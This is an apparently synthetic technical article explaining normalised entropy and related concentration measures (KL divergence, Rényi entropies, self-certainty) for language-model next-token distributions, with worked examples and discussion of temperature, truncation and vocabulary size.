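# Normalised entropy of next-token distributions as a measure of how concentrated a language model's outputs are

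## Next-token distributions and the normalised entropy formula

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. At every step it gives a probability to each piece that could come next, and the software running the model picks one. Normalised entropy condenses these probabilities, which can number a quarter of a million, into one number between 0 and 1. It is 0 when one piece has all the probability and 1 when every piece is equally likely. Researchers use it, or one minus it, to describe how concentrated the model's probabilities are at a given point in a text.

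### From text to probabilities

A language model outputs text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can output. The vocabulary size, V, ranges from about 32,000 for Mistral-7B to about 256,000 for Gemma-2-27B among the models that Hryszko (2026) measured in *The Randomness Floor*.

Given the text so far, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Softmax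 never returns exactly zero, so in principle every token in a real vocabulary has some probability.

Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. Two common settings, temperature and truncation, change the distribution before sampling. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 2 the four probabilities become roughly 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18, and at temperature 0.5 they become 0.73, 0.18, 0.045 and 0.045. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The top-k rule keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least p. With k = 2, two tokens remain in the example, with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33. An entropy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes the distribution before or after these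 adjustments.

Training also affects how concentrated the next-token distribution is. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An aligned model has had further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards, and is the kind people use in chat products.

### Entropy by hand

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

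H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The quantity −log pᵢ is the token's surprisal: zero for a certain token, and larger the less probable the token is. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability. Natural logarithms give a result in nats and base-2 logarithms give bits; one nat is about 1.443 bits. For the four-token example at temperature 1:

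| Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6931 | 0.3466 |
| 0.25 | 1.3863 | 0.3466 |
| 0.125 | 2.0794 | 0.2599 |
| 0.125 | 2.0794 | 0.2599 |
| **Entropy** | | **1.2130** |

The exponential of the entropy, here 3.36, is the effective number of choices, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. It need not be a whole number. The calculation for a real model has the same steps but more terms. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of self-correction in code generation, describes these steps as extracting the logits, applying softmax and computing the entropy.

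The formula comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities and grows with the number of options when all are equally likely. He also required that, when a choice is split into successive smaller ones, the total equal the sum of their entropies, each weighted by how often that choice arises. He proved that only −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ meets these requirements, where the constant K sets the unit. The example illustrates the last one. The first choice is between the leading token and "one of the others", an even split with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Half the time, a second choice follows among three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which has an entropy of 1.040 nats. The total is 0.693 + ½ × 1.040 = 1.213, as before. Shannon wrote, though, that the real justification of his definitions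 lay in what followed from them, not in this theorem.

### Dividing by log V

Entropy has a floor of 0, which it reaches only when one token has probability 1, and a ceiling of log V, which it reaches only when all V tokens are equally likely. Dividing by the ceiling puts it on a fixed scale:

normalised entropy = H / log V

concentration score = 1 − H / log V

With V = 4, the maximum entropy is 1.386 nats, so the example has a normalised entropy of 0.875 and a concentration score of 0.125. At temperature 0.5 the normalised entropy falls to 0.59, and at temperature 2 it rises to 0.97.

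The concentration score also measures how far the distribution lies from a uniform one. The usual tool for such comparisons is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same tokens it is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ): the average, over tokens drawn from p, of how much more probable the token is under p than under q, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Let q be the uniform distribution u, in which every token has probability 1/V. Since the pᵢ sum to 1,

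KL(p‖u) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ · V) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + log V = log V − H

KL(p‖u) / log V = 1 − H / log V

In the example, KL(p‖u) = 0.5 log 2 + 0.25 log 1 + 2 × 0.125 log 0.5 = 0.173 nats. Dividing this by 1.386 again gives 0.125.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and a popular related measure uses the opposite order from the concentration score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, defined "self-certainty" as KL(u‖p), averaged over the tokens of an answer, and used it to choose among several answers to the same question. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies self-certainty to candidate steps of reasoning. KL(u‖p) weights every token equally, so the thousands of tokens with almost no probability dominate the result. When a four-token distribution changes from 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01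 to 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, KL(p‖u) rises from 1.22 to 1.36 nats, close to its maximum of 1.39, while KL(u‖p) rises from 2.08 to 3.80. KL(u‖p) has no upper limit, so dividing it by log V would not yield a score between 0 and 1.

Normalised entropy does not depend on the base of the logarithm. Changing the base multiplies the entropy and its ceiling by the same constant, which cancels in the ratio. In bits, the example has an entropy of 1.75 and a ceiling of 2, and the ratio is still 0.875. The entropy and the ceiling must use the same base, which is easy to get wrong. In *Assessing GPT Model Uncertainty in Mathematical OCR Tasks via Entropy Analysis*, Kaltchenko (2024) calculates normalised entropy for a vocabulary of 10,000 with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and a remaining 0.10, which he treats as one token. The printed sum has its first term in bits and the other three in nats.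 It comes to 1.224, which he divides by a ceiling of 13.29 bits to get 0.092. In consistent units, the entropy is 1.571 bits or 1.089 nats, and the normalised value is 0.118 either way.

### A measure with many names

The ratio dates from the start of information theory, when Shannon defined the "relative entropy" of a source of symbols as its entropy divided by the maximum possible with the same symbols, and its "redundancy" as one minus that. (Many later writers use "relative entropy" for KL divergence, so the old name can be confusing.) He estimated the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50%, ignoring statistical structure that spans more than about eight letters, and took this to mean that the structure of the language determines half of what we write. There is no reason to expect a language model to score 0.5, because Shannon's figure is calculated over letters and averaged across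 all of a source's contexts, while a concentration score is calculated over tokens at one position in one text.

Ecologists use the same formula to measure how evenly individuals are spread among species. *Does Evenness Even Exist?* (Alroy, 2025) traces the idea to early work on information theory by Ramon Margalef and then to E. C. Pielou, whose index J is H / ln S, where S is the number of species. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) treats this ratio as a relative evenness and one minus the ratio as a relative inequality. *Quantifying evenness and linking it to diversity, beta diversity, and similarity* (Chao and Ricotta) generalises the KL version, measuring unevenness as a normalised divergence from a completely even community.

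Some ecologists have criticised J, and part of their criticism also applies to language models. Kvålseth (2015), in *Evenness indices once again*, notes that two species with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 get a J of 0.81, although by Euclidean distance that community is exactly halfway between total dominance and perfect evenness. The same arithmetic applies to tokens, so a normalised entropy of 0.5 does not mean that a distribution is "half uniform". Alroy's objections are less relevant to language models. He removed the most common species from each of 2,580 field inventories and found that J changed erratically, with a rank correlation of only 0.755 between the values before and after. Such dependence on one species is a fault in a measure meant to describe a whole community, but it is closer to what someone needs when asking whether a single token dominates a prediction. Alroy also found that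 J shifts when the counts are resampled, but anyone with access to a model's logits can compute its probabilities in full instead of estimating them from a small sample.

Language model researchers have reintroduced the measure several times, usually under a new name. In *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2024) define Conf, short for confidence, as 1 − H / log V, and use it to decide how many tokens a truncation rule should keep. Their method treats the probabilities of the k most probable tokens as known and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. In the four-token example, Conf is 0 with no known tokens, 0.104 with one and 0.125 with two, then stops rising because the last two tokens are equally likely. The decoder adds tokens until the next one would raise Conf by less than a preset threshold. Kaltchenko keeps the name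 "normalized entropy" in his study of GPT-4o reading equations from images. Hryszko starts from the KL form, names it Entropic Deviation, and reports it for 31,200 generated texts from seven models.

Other versions change the divisor. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether various scores can predict when generated code is wrong. One of these scores, "token negentropy", uses only the K most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and divides by log K instead of log V. The "EntropyInv" baseline in *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) likewise uses the top 20 probabilities. These scores also run from 0 to 1 and are higher for more concentrated distributions, but they are not interchangeable with the full-vocabulary score. In the four-token example, the top two tokens alone give a negentropy of 0.08, while the whole distribution has a concentration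 score of 0.125.

### Quantities that are easy to mistake for it

"Normalised" often refers to length. Length-normalised sequence entropy is the sum of the entropies at all positions of a generated text, divided by the number of tokens. It is measured in nats per token and can be well above 1. For a model with V = 128,000, log V is 11.76, so a length-normalised entropy of 2.35 nats corresponds to a normalised entropy of 0.20. A related measure, length-normalised negative log-likelihood, averages the surprisal of only the tokens that the model produced. The two measures can differ widely on a single token but tend to agree on long generated texts. Shannon proved this agreement for the simpler sources he studied, and *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) relies on it.

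Kaltchenko defines normalised entropy as H / log V, but in his experiments he reports the average surprisal of the chosen tokens under that name, without dividing by log V. When GPT-4o transcribed a page of equations scanned at 300 dots per inch, it produced 453 tokens with a total surprisal of 7.77 bits, and the reported "normalized entropy" of 0.0171 is the total surprisal divided by the number of tokens. Dividing that by log V, which is 13.29 bits in his worked example, would have given about 0.0013. The reported value rose to 0.082 as the image resolution fell to 72 dots per inch, which is a rise in surprisal per token. These results come from one page of one document, and none of the values are on the 0-to-1 scale.

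Cross-entropy averages the model's surprisal over tokens from a second distribution, usually text written by people, and pretraining minimises it. It can also be divided by log V, though some users of the term "normalised cross-entropy" divide by the entropy of a simple baseline predictor instead. Normalised entropy can never exceed 1, because it averages surprisal over the model's own distribution, but cross-entropy divided by log V can. If the reference text continues with the fourth token of the example, which has probability 0.125, the surprisal is 2.079 nats, and dividing by 1.386 gives 1.5. A value above 1 means that the model gave that token less probability than a uniform guess would have.

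Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. In standard use, the model did not write the text, so perplexity measures how well the model predicts someone else's words. Some authors also use "perplexity" for the effective number of choices, exp(H). Kang and colleagues call this "distributional perplexity", which avoids the ambiguity. Hryszko equates perplexity with exp(H) and writes that lower perplexity, meaning better prediction, implies higher Entropic Deviation, then notes that researchers typically measure perplexity on held-out text. The implication is true by definition for exp(H), but for perplexity on held-out text it holds only if the next tokens follow the model's own distribution.

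A model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each has an effective number of choices of 1.18 and a concentration score of 0.88, whatever the reference text contains. The perplexity at that position is 1.03 if the reference text continues with the most probable token and 100 if it continues with one of the others.

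## What the number says about a single distribution

### Reading the scale

Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With that vocabulary, an even split between two tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.06 and a concentration score of 0.94. The two tokens could be "yes" and "no", so a score of 0.94 does not mean the model is 94% sure. The table gives the values for various numbers of equally likely tokens when every other token has a probability of zero.

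| Equally likely tokens | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 128,256 | 11.76 | 1 | 0 |

The scale is logarithmic, so doubling the effective number of choices adds 0.059 whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. A value of 0.5 corresponds to about 358 equally likely tokens, the square root of the vocabulary size. Raising the vocabulary size, V, to the power of the normalised entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is 1.12 for a normalised entropy of 0.01, 3.2 for 0.1 and 34 for 0.3.

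Language models' next-token distributions mostly fall near the bottom of this scale. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that, in text models wrote while reasoning through problems, 50.64% of tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats. The low-entropy tokens were often word endings, fragments of code or parts of mathematical expressions. With V = 128,256, the two thresholds correspond to normalised entropies of 0.0009 and 0.057. Four-fifths of the positions would therefore fall in the lowest 6% of the scale, which covers everything from near-certainty to a choice between two tokens. Rounding to one decimal place would erase nearly all of the differences between them. Values of 0.02 and 0.04 look similar but correspond to 1.27 and 1.60 effective choices. The entropy in nats or the effective number of choices is easier to read at this end of the scale.

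### Equal entropy, different shapes

Suppose one distribution gives two tokens 0.5 each, and another gives one token 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 equally among 40 others. The first has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The second has

H = −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log(0.1/40) = 0.095 + 0.599 = 0.694

Two distributions can have the same normalised entropy, 0.059, and still produce different text. Suppose one gives two tokens equal probability, while the other gives one token a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among 40 others. Two independent samples match half the time with the first distribution and 81% of the time with the second.

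Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, call entropy "a lossy descriptor". When they prompted Llama3.2-1B with "I love", the next-token distribution had an entropy of 7.68, apparently in bits like the other entropies they plot. That is 5.32 nats, or about 205 effective choices and a normalised entropy of 0.45. They then adjusted random logits until the entropy was also 7.68, and the resulting distribution had a very different shape.

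In the same study, researchers chose target distributions and searched for prompts that would make a model produce them. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easier to approximate than those in between. Among targets with the same moderate entropy, those in which a few tokens had far more probability than the rest were easier. A mid-range value may therefore be more likely to come from a few high-probability tokens and a long tail than from hundreds of about equally likely tokens, although both can have the same entropy.

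Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens have the probability, so an even split between "big" and "large" gets the same score as one between "guilty" and "innocent".

### The weight of the tail

Unlikely tokens can contribute most of the entropy even when their total probability is small. If one token has a probability of h and the other V − 1 tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is

H = −h log h − (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(V − 1))

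*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) uses this family of distributions to generate artificial texts with a controlled degree of concentration. With h = 0.99 and V = 128,256, the leading token contributes 0.010 nats to the entropy and the tail contributes 0.164. The tail accounts for 94% of the 0.174-nat total, although the model would sample a tail token only about once in a hundred draws. If a single token had all of the remaining 0.01 probability, the entropy would be 0.056 nats, about a third as much.

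The range of possible entropies widens as the most probable token loses probability. When that token has probability 0.5, the entropy can be as low as 0.69 nats, if one other token has the rest, or as high as 6.57 nats, if all the others share it equally. The normalised entropy then ranges from 0.06 to 0.56.

Real tails are not uniform, so these are extreme cases. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens with that of the whole vocabulary and found a correlation of 0.999. This supports using the top 20 to tell high-entropy positions from low-entropy ones. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that the tail contributes a negligible amount, because the correlation would be just as high if the top-20 figure were always 20% too low.

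In at least one model, the tail holds a substantial share of the probability. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, measured the next-token distributions of GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on human-written text. On average, 22.6% of the probability lay outside the 50 most probable tokens.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives an upper bound on the entropy missed by using only the K most probable tokens. The bound does not require the individual probabilities of the omitted tokens. If Q is their total probability and M is their number, the missing entropy is at most Q log(M/Q), which it reaches when they are all equally likely. For the top 20 of 128,256 tokens, Q = 0.01 allows up to 0.164 nats of missing entropy, while Q = 0.0001 allows only 0.002. If the sampler keeps just 50 tokens, M is 30, and Q = 0.01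 allows 0.080 nats. The bound is most useful when compared with the measured entropy, since a possible error of 0.08 nats is small relative to 2 nats but eight times as large as 0.01.

### How temperature changes the entropy

For fixed logits that are not all equal, a higher temperature always gives a higher entropy. Write zᵢ for the logits, T for the temperature and Z for the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens. Then pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/Z, so log pᵢ = zᵢ/T − log Z. Let μ = Σ pᵢzᵢ be the average logit, weighted by probability. Substituting into the definition of entropy gives

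H = log Z − μ/T

The derivative of log Z with respect to T is −μ/T². The derivative of μ/T is (dμ/dT)/T − μ/T². The two μ/T² terms cancel, leaving

dH/dT = −(dμ/dT)/T

Each probability changes at the rate dpᵢ/dT = −pᵢ(zᵢ − μ)/T², so tokens with above-average logits lose probability as the temperature rises. Multiplying by zᵢ and summing gives dμ/dT = −Var(z)/T², where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, again weighted by probability. Therefore

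dH/dT = Var(z)/T³

The variance is positive unless all the logits are equal, so the entropy rises with temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove the same result using the inverse temperature, 1/T. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) derives the T³ form for attention weights, which a language model also computes with a softmax.

In the four-token example with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the variance at temperature 1 is 0.330. Raising the temperature to 1.1 should therefore add roughly 0.033 nats of entropy. The exact increase is 0.029 nats, from 1.213 to 1.242, because the derivative shrinks as the temperature rises.

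The formula also explains why temperature has little effect where a model is nearly certain. With only two tokens whose logits differ by 1, the derivative at temperature 1 is 0.197. If the logits differ by 10, the derivative is 0.0045, because the less likely token has so little weight in the variance.

Lowering the temperature makes a distribution more concentrated by other measures as well as entropy. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so a lower temperature increases every ratio of a more probable token to a less probable one. The total probability of the k most probable tokens therefore rises or stays the same for every k. One distribution majorises another when its k most probable tokens total at least as much as the other's for every k. Mattei and Loureiro point out that majorisation is a stronger condition than lower entropy. It also implies a higher top-token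 probability and a lower value of every measure in the Rényi family, described below.

They also show that changing the temperature is the least disruptive way to reach a chosen entropy. Of all distributions q with that entropy, the one with the smallest KL(q‖p), the divergence from the original distribution p, is p at some other temperature, provided that p has a single most probable token and no zero probabilities. In one of their examples, a distribution of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 reaches an entropy of 0.9 nats at a temperature of about 2.7.

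These results apply to one position with the preceding text held fixed. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a two-token example in which raising the temperature can lower the entropy of the whole text, because the model becomes more likely to generate a first token after which the second is almost certain.

### How truncation changes the entropy

Top-k and top-p remove the least likely tokens and rescale the rest, so every surviving probability rises. The j most probable tokens now total at least as much as before, for any j, so the truncated distribution majorises the original. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (2018) states that Shannon entropy and every Rényi entropy of positive order are Schur-concave, so they never rise when one distribution is replaced by another that majorises it. Truncation therefore cannot raise any of these entropies, and it lowers Shannon entropy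 whenever the removed tokens had any probability. In the four-token example, keeping the top two tokens reduces the Shannon entropy from 1.213 to 0.637 nats.

The argument depends on removing the least likely tokens. Srivastava gives a counterexample with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Removing the most likely token leaves an even split between the other two and raises the Shannon entropy from 0.394 to 0.693 nats. A rule that bans specific words could have this effect.

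Truncation to k tokens also limits the entropy to at most log k at any temperature. For k = 50 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the normalised entropy cannot exceed 0.33, so a low value may reflect the sampler's settings rather than the model's probabilities. Srivastava notes that this limit applies only to a fixed set of tokens. With top-p, raising the temperature before truncation can bring more tokens into the set.

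The choice of divisor can reverse the apparent effect of truncation. In the four-token example, truncating to two tokens lowers the normalised entropy from 0.875 to 0.459 if the divisor stays at log 4, but raises it to 0.918 if the divisor changes to log 2, because the two remaining tokens have fairly even probabilities. Both figures are correct, but only 0.459 reflects how much truncation narrowed the original choice.

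### Other measures of concentration

Several common alternatives to Shannon entropy belong to one family, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

Rényi entropy of a higher order α gives more weight to the most probable tokens. Order 0 is the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero probability, which is log V for every untruncated softmax over a vocabulary of V tokens, so it can't show how concentrated the distribution is. Shannon entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. Order 2 is the collision entropy, −log Σ pᵢ², where the collision probability Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two independent samples are the same token. As α approaches infinity, the entropy approaches the min-entropy, −log of the highest probability. For any distribution, the entropy never increases as the order rises.

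Each of these entropies equals log n when n tokens are equally likely, so dividing the entropy by log V gives a score from 0 to 1, and taking the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of choices. The table compares these effective numbers at V = 128,256.

| Distribution | Min-entropy | Collision entropy | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 2 | 2 | 2 |
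| 0.9 on one, 0.1 over 40 others | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 on one, 0.01 over all others | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 on one, 0.5 over all others | 2 | 4 | 716 |

The last row shows how much the measures can differ. Sampling from this distribution gives the top token half the time and almost any other token the rest of the time. No single one of the three numbers is enough to identify this pattern, but a large gap between them is a sign of a dominant token with a long tail.

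Top-token probability is the best measure of how often sampling will return the most likely token, and the easiest to explain. Min-entropy ranks distributions identically and is useful mainly for comparison with other entropies. Neither depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. *Top-b* (2026), which proposes a new truncation rule, gives two real examples. After "2+2=", the model gave the token "4" a probability of 39.75%, and top-p with p = 0.9 kept 14 tokens. After a passage ending "The battle that ensued", it gave "was" a probability of 46.00%, and top-p kept 44 tokens. The second distribution has the higher top-token probability, but it takes about three times as many tokens to reach 90%.

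Collision probability is the rate at which pairs of samples match, so it suits questions about repeated sampling. It can also be estimated without access to the model's probabilities. If 20 independent samples of the next token contain one token 15 times and another 5 times, then 115 of the 190 possible pairs match, which gives an estimate of 0.61. Srivastava notes that this estimate is unbiased, though its logarithm is not. Shannon entropy calculated from the observed frequencies in a small sample is too low on average, partly because the sample misses rare tokens.

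Squaring also makes collision probability almost insensitive to the tail. *Beyond Entropy* (2026), a study of training models to reason, prefers order 2 for this reason, arguing that Shannon entropy is poorly suited to very large vocabularies with heavy tails. *LP-SFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method meant to preserve plausible alternatives, reports effective numbers from both orders, calculated from the rescaled probabilities of the 30 most probable tokens. This truncation removes most of the far tail's influence from the Shannon figure, so the remaining gap between the two numbers reflects differences among the leading candidates.

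A change can also make a distribution more concentrated by one order of entropy and less concentrated by another. Suppose that training slightly raises the logit of one token. *Beyond Entropy* finds that collision entropy falls if the token's probability is above Σ pᵢ² and rises if it is below. For Shannon entropy, the threshold is exp(−H), one divided by the effective number of choices. This threshold is never higher than Σ pᵢ², so raising the logit of a token whose probability lies between the two lowers Shannon entropy but raises collision entropy.

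Measures of spread can also change in opposite directions during training. Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds at temperature 1, then measured its next-token distributions on human-written text. The average Shannon entropy rose by 0.52 nats and the average collision entropy by 0.58, indicating flatter distributions, but the average number of tokens with a probability above one in a million fell from 6,728 to 3,665.

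Shannon entropy is the natural measure for a whole text because Shannon's rule for adding up the entropies of successive choices doesn't hold for entropies of any other order. For a single position, the effective number exp(H) is usually better. It contains the same information as H, and most readers understand "two choices" more easily than "a normalised entropy of 0.059".

### Self-certainty and the reverse divergence

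Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues use to choose among sampled answers, reverses the KL divergence behind the concentration score. With u as the uniform distribution, its value at one position is

KL(u‖p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V pᵢ)

Self-certainty gives every token equal weight, so if all the tokens outside the leading ones share a total probability of ε equally, its value is very close to −log ε. In that case, it depends on the tail's total probability and hardly at all on how the leading tokens divide the rest.

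This can reverse a ranking. Consider two distributions with V = 128,256:

| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Concentration score | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at almost 0.5 each, one in a million over the rest | 0.693 | 0.941 | 13.8 |
| One token at 0.99, 0.01 over the rest | 0.174 | 0.985 | 4.6 |

The second distribution is more concentrated by entropy, but the first scores far higher on self-certainty, even though it gives two tokens equal probability. Self-certainty is therefore a better measure of how little probability a model gives the rest of the vocabulary than of whether it favours a single token.

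Signal processing has a closely related measure called spectral flatness, the geometric mean of a set of values divided by their arithmetic mean. For a next-token distribution, this equals exp(−KL(u‖p)), so it ranks distributions in the opposite order to self-certainty. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) included flatness and entropy among six measures of a model's output as they disrupted its ability to name pictures. They note that flatness depends mainly on the tail of the distribution, whereas entropy depends mainly on the bulk of the probability. They calculated all six measures over the full vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to preserve the tail.

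Truncation makes self-certainty useless. If any token has a probability of exactly zero, its log probability is minus infinity and self-certainty is infinite, whatever the other tokens' probabilities are. Rounding a very small probability down to zero has the same effect. Entropy stays finite because p log p approaches 0 as p does.

For fixed, unequal logits, raising the temperature always makes the distribution less concentrated by both measures, increasing entropy and reducing self-certainty. Rewarding high self-certainty and rewarding low entropy also tend to have similar effects in training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with self-certainty as the only reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, then proved that this reward lowers a model's entropy. Their proof assumes that training can adjust the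 logits in each context independently.

The gradient of self-certainty at a single position helps explain the agreement. The derivative with respect to a token's logit is pᵢ − 1/V, so following the gradient raises the logits of more probable tokens by more than those of less probable ones. This widens the gaps between logits and lowers the entropy. But if two tokens are exactly tied as the most probable, their logits rise by the same amount, so self-certainty can grow without limit while the entropy never falls below log 2.

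## Vocabulary size and the choice of tokeniser

The examples so far compare distributions over a single vocabulary, but researchers also compare models whose vocabularies differ in size. Hryszko writes that dividing by log V makes scores comparable between such models, and cites the similar averages of three large models as support. Dividing by log V puts every model's score on a scale from 0 to 1, but models that are equally uncertain about the text can still have different scores.

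### What the divisor corrects

The table gives log V for five common vocabulary sizes and, for each, the normalised entropy of a distribution with an entropy of 1 nat (2.7 effective choices).

| Vocabulary size | Example | log V | Normalised entropy of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | Mistral 7B | 10.37 | 0.096 |
| 50,257 | GPT-2 | 10.82 | 0.092 |
| 128,256 | Llama 3 8B | 11.76 | 0.085 |
| 151,936 | Qwen3 8B | 11.93 | 0.084 |
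| 256,000 | Gemma 7B | 12.45 | 0.080 |

The largest vocabulary has eight times as many tokens as the smallest, but its logarithm is only a fifth larger.

Dividing entropy by log V gives it the same maximum for every vocabulary size V. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider untrained models, which give every token about the same probability. Their average surprisal is log V per token, so the model with the smallest vocabulary gets the best raw score, although none of them has learned anything. After division by log V, they all score 1.

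Normalised entropies below 1 are comparable across vocabularies of different sizes only if entropy grows in proportion to log V, and often it doesn't. For example, an even choice between "yes" and "no" has the same entropy in any vocabulary, so its normalised entropy is lower in a larger vocabulary.

The divisor, log V, also counts tokens that the model never uses. Suppose a developer adds 32,000 dummy tokens to a vocabulary of 32,000, and training pushes their probabilities to practically zero. The model writes the same text with the same entropy, but log V rises from 10.37 to 11.07. For an entropy of 1 nat, the normalised entropy falls from 0.096 to 0.090, which makes the unchanged outputs look more concentrated.

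Real vocabularies contain such tokens, though far fewer of them. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes extending Mistral's vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,064 tokens, to make room for a padding token and to reach a multiple of 64, which the hardware processes faster. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that 99 of Gemma 3's 262,144 tokens are deliberately unused. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many models for tokens that had rarely or never appeared in training, and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. They explain that every training step adjusts the output weights of all tokens, so a model learns to give very low logits to tokens that are never the right answer. They confirmed 2,450 such tokens among the 151,646 in Qwen1.5 32B. Removing all of them would lower log V by only 0.14%, so unused tokens, though a flaw in principle, are rarely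 a practical problem.

### How far real models are from uniform

No useful model comes close to a uniform distribution over its vocabulary. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the nth most common word is proportional to 1/n. If tokens followed the same law, a model that ignored context and always gave each token its overall frequency would have an entropy of 8.11 nats for a vocabulary of V = 128,256 tokens, or a normalised entropy of 0.69. A model that makes good use of context would average less.

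*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) shows that the entropy of a context-free model's next-token distribution keeps growing with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, V. Dividing by log V therefore corrects for vocabulary size quite well in this case, and the model would score 0.70 with 32,000 tokens and 0.68 with 256,000. The correction works less well for predictions in context, where the number of plausible continuations depends mostly on the text.

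A concentration score of 0 means that every token is equally likely, but the resulting distribution over text also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Common strings become single tokens, so picking tokens uniformly at random already favours common text. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured this effect on English web pages. A uniform model has a surprisal of 8 bits per byte of text when the only tokens are the 256 single bytes, 3.24 with 24,114 tokens, and 3.93 with about a million.

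### The same uncertainty in different tokens

Suppose a model is equally likely to output any of 100 words. One tokeniser splits each word into two tokens, with ten equally likely options for each token. Another represents each word with its own token.

| | Two tokens per word | One token per word |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 32,000 | 256,000 |
| Entropy per token (nats) | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| Normalised entropy per token | 0.22 | 0.37 |
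| Entropy per word (nats) | 4.605 | 4.605 |

Both models produce each word 1% of the time, so their uncertainty is identical. Yet one has twice the entropy per token of the other, and dividing by log V only reduces that ratio to 1.67. To remove the difference, log V would have to double when token length doubles, which would take a vocabulary of 32,000², or about a billion tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe an artificial tokeniser for which log V does grow in exact proportion to token length. It cuts text into blocks of k bytes and has a token for every possible block, so its vocabulary size is 256^k.

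Ordinary tokenisers differ less than those in the 100-word example, but the division can still increase the difference between them. Taylor and McCoy report how many tokens various models use to encode WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The table uses their counts and assumes all the models have the same total entropy over the text, chosen so that Llama 3 averages 2 nats per token.

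| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens | Entropy per token (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 288,768 | 2.00 | 0.170 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32,000 | 328,704 | 1.76 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3 | 151,936 | 299,008 | 1.93 | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,144 | 294,912 | 1.96 | 0.157 |

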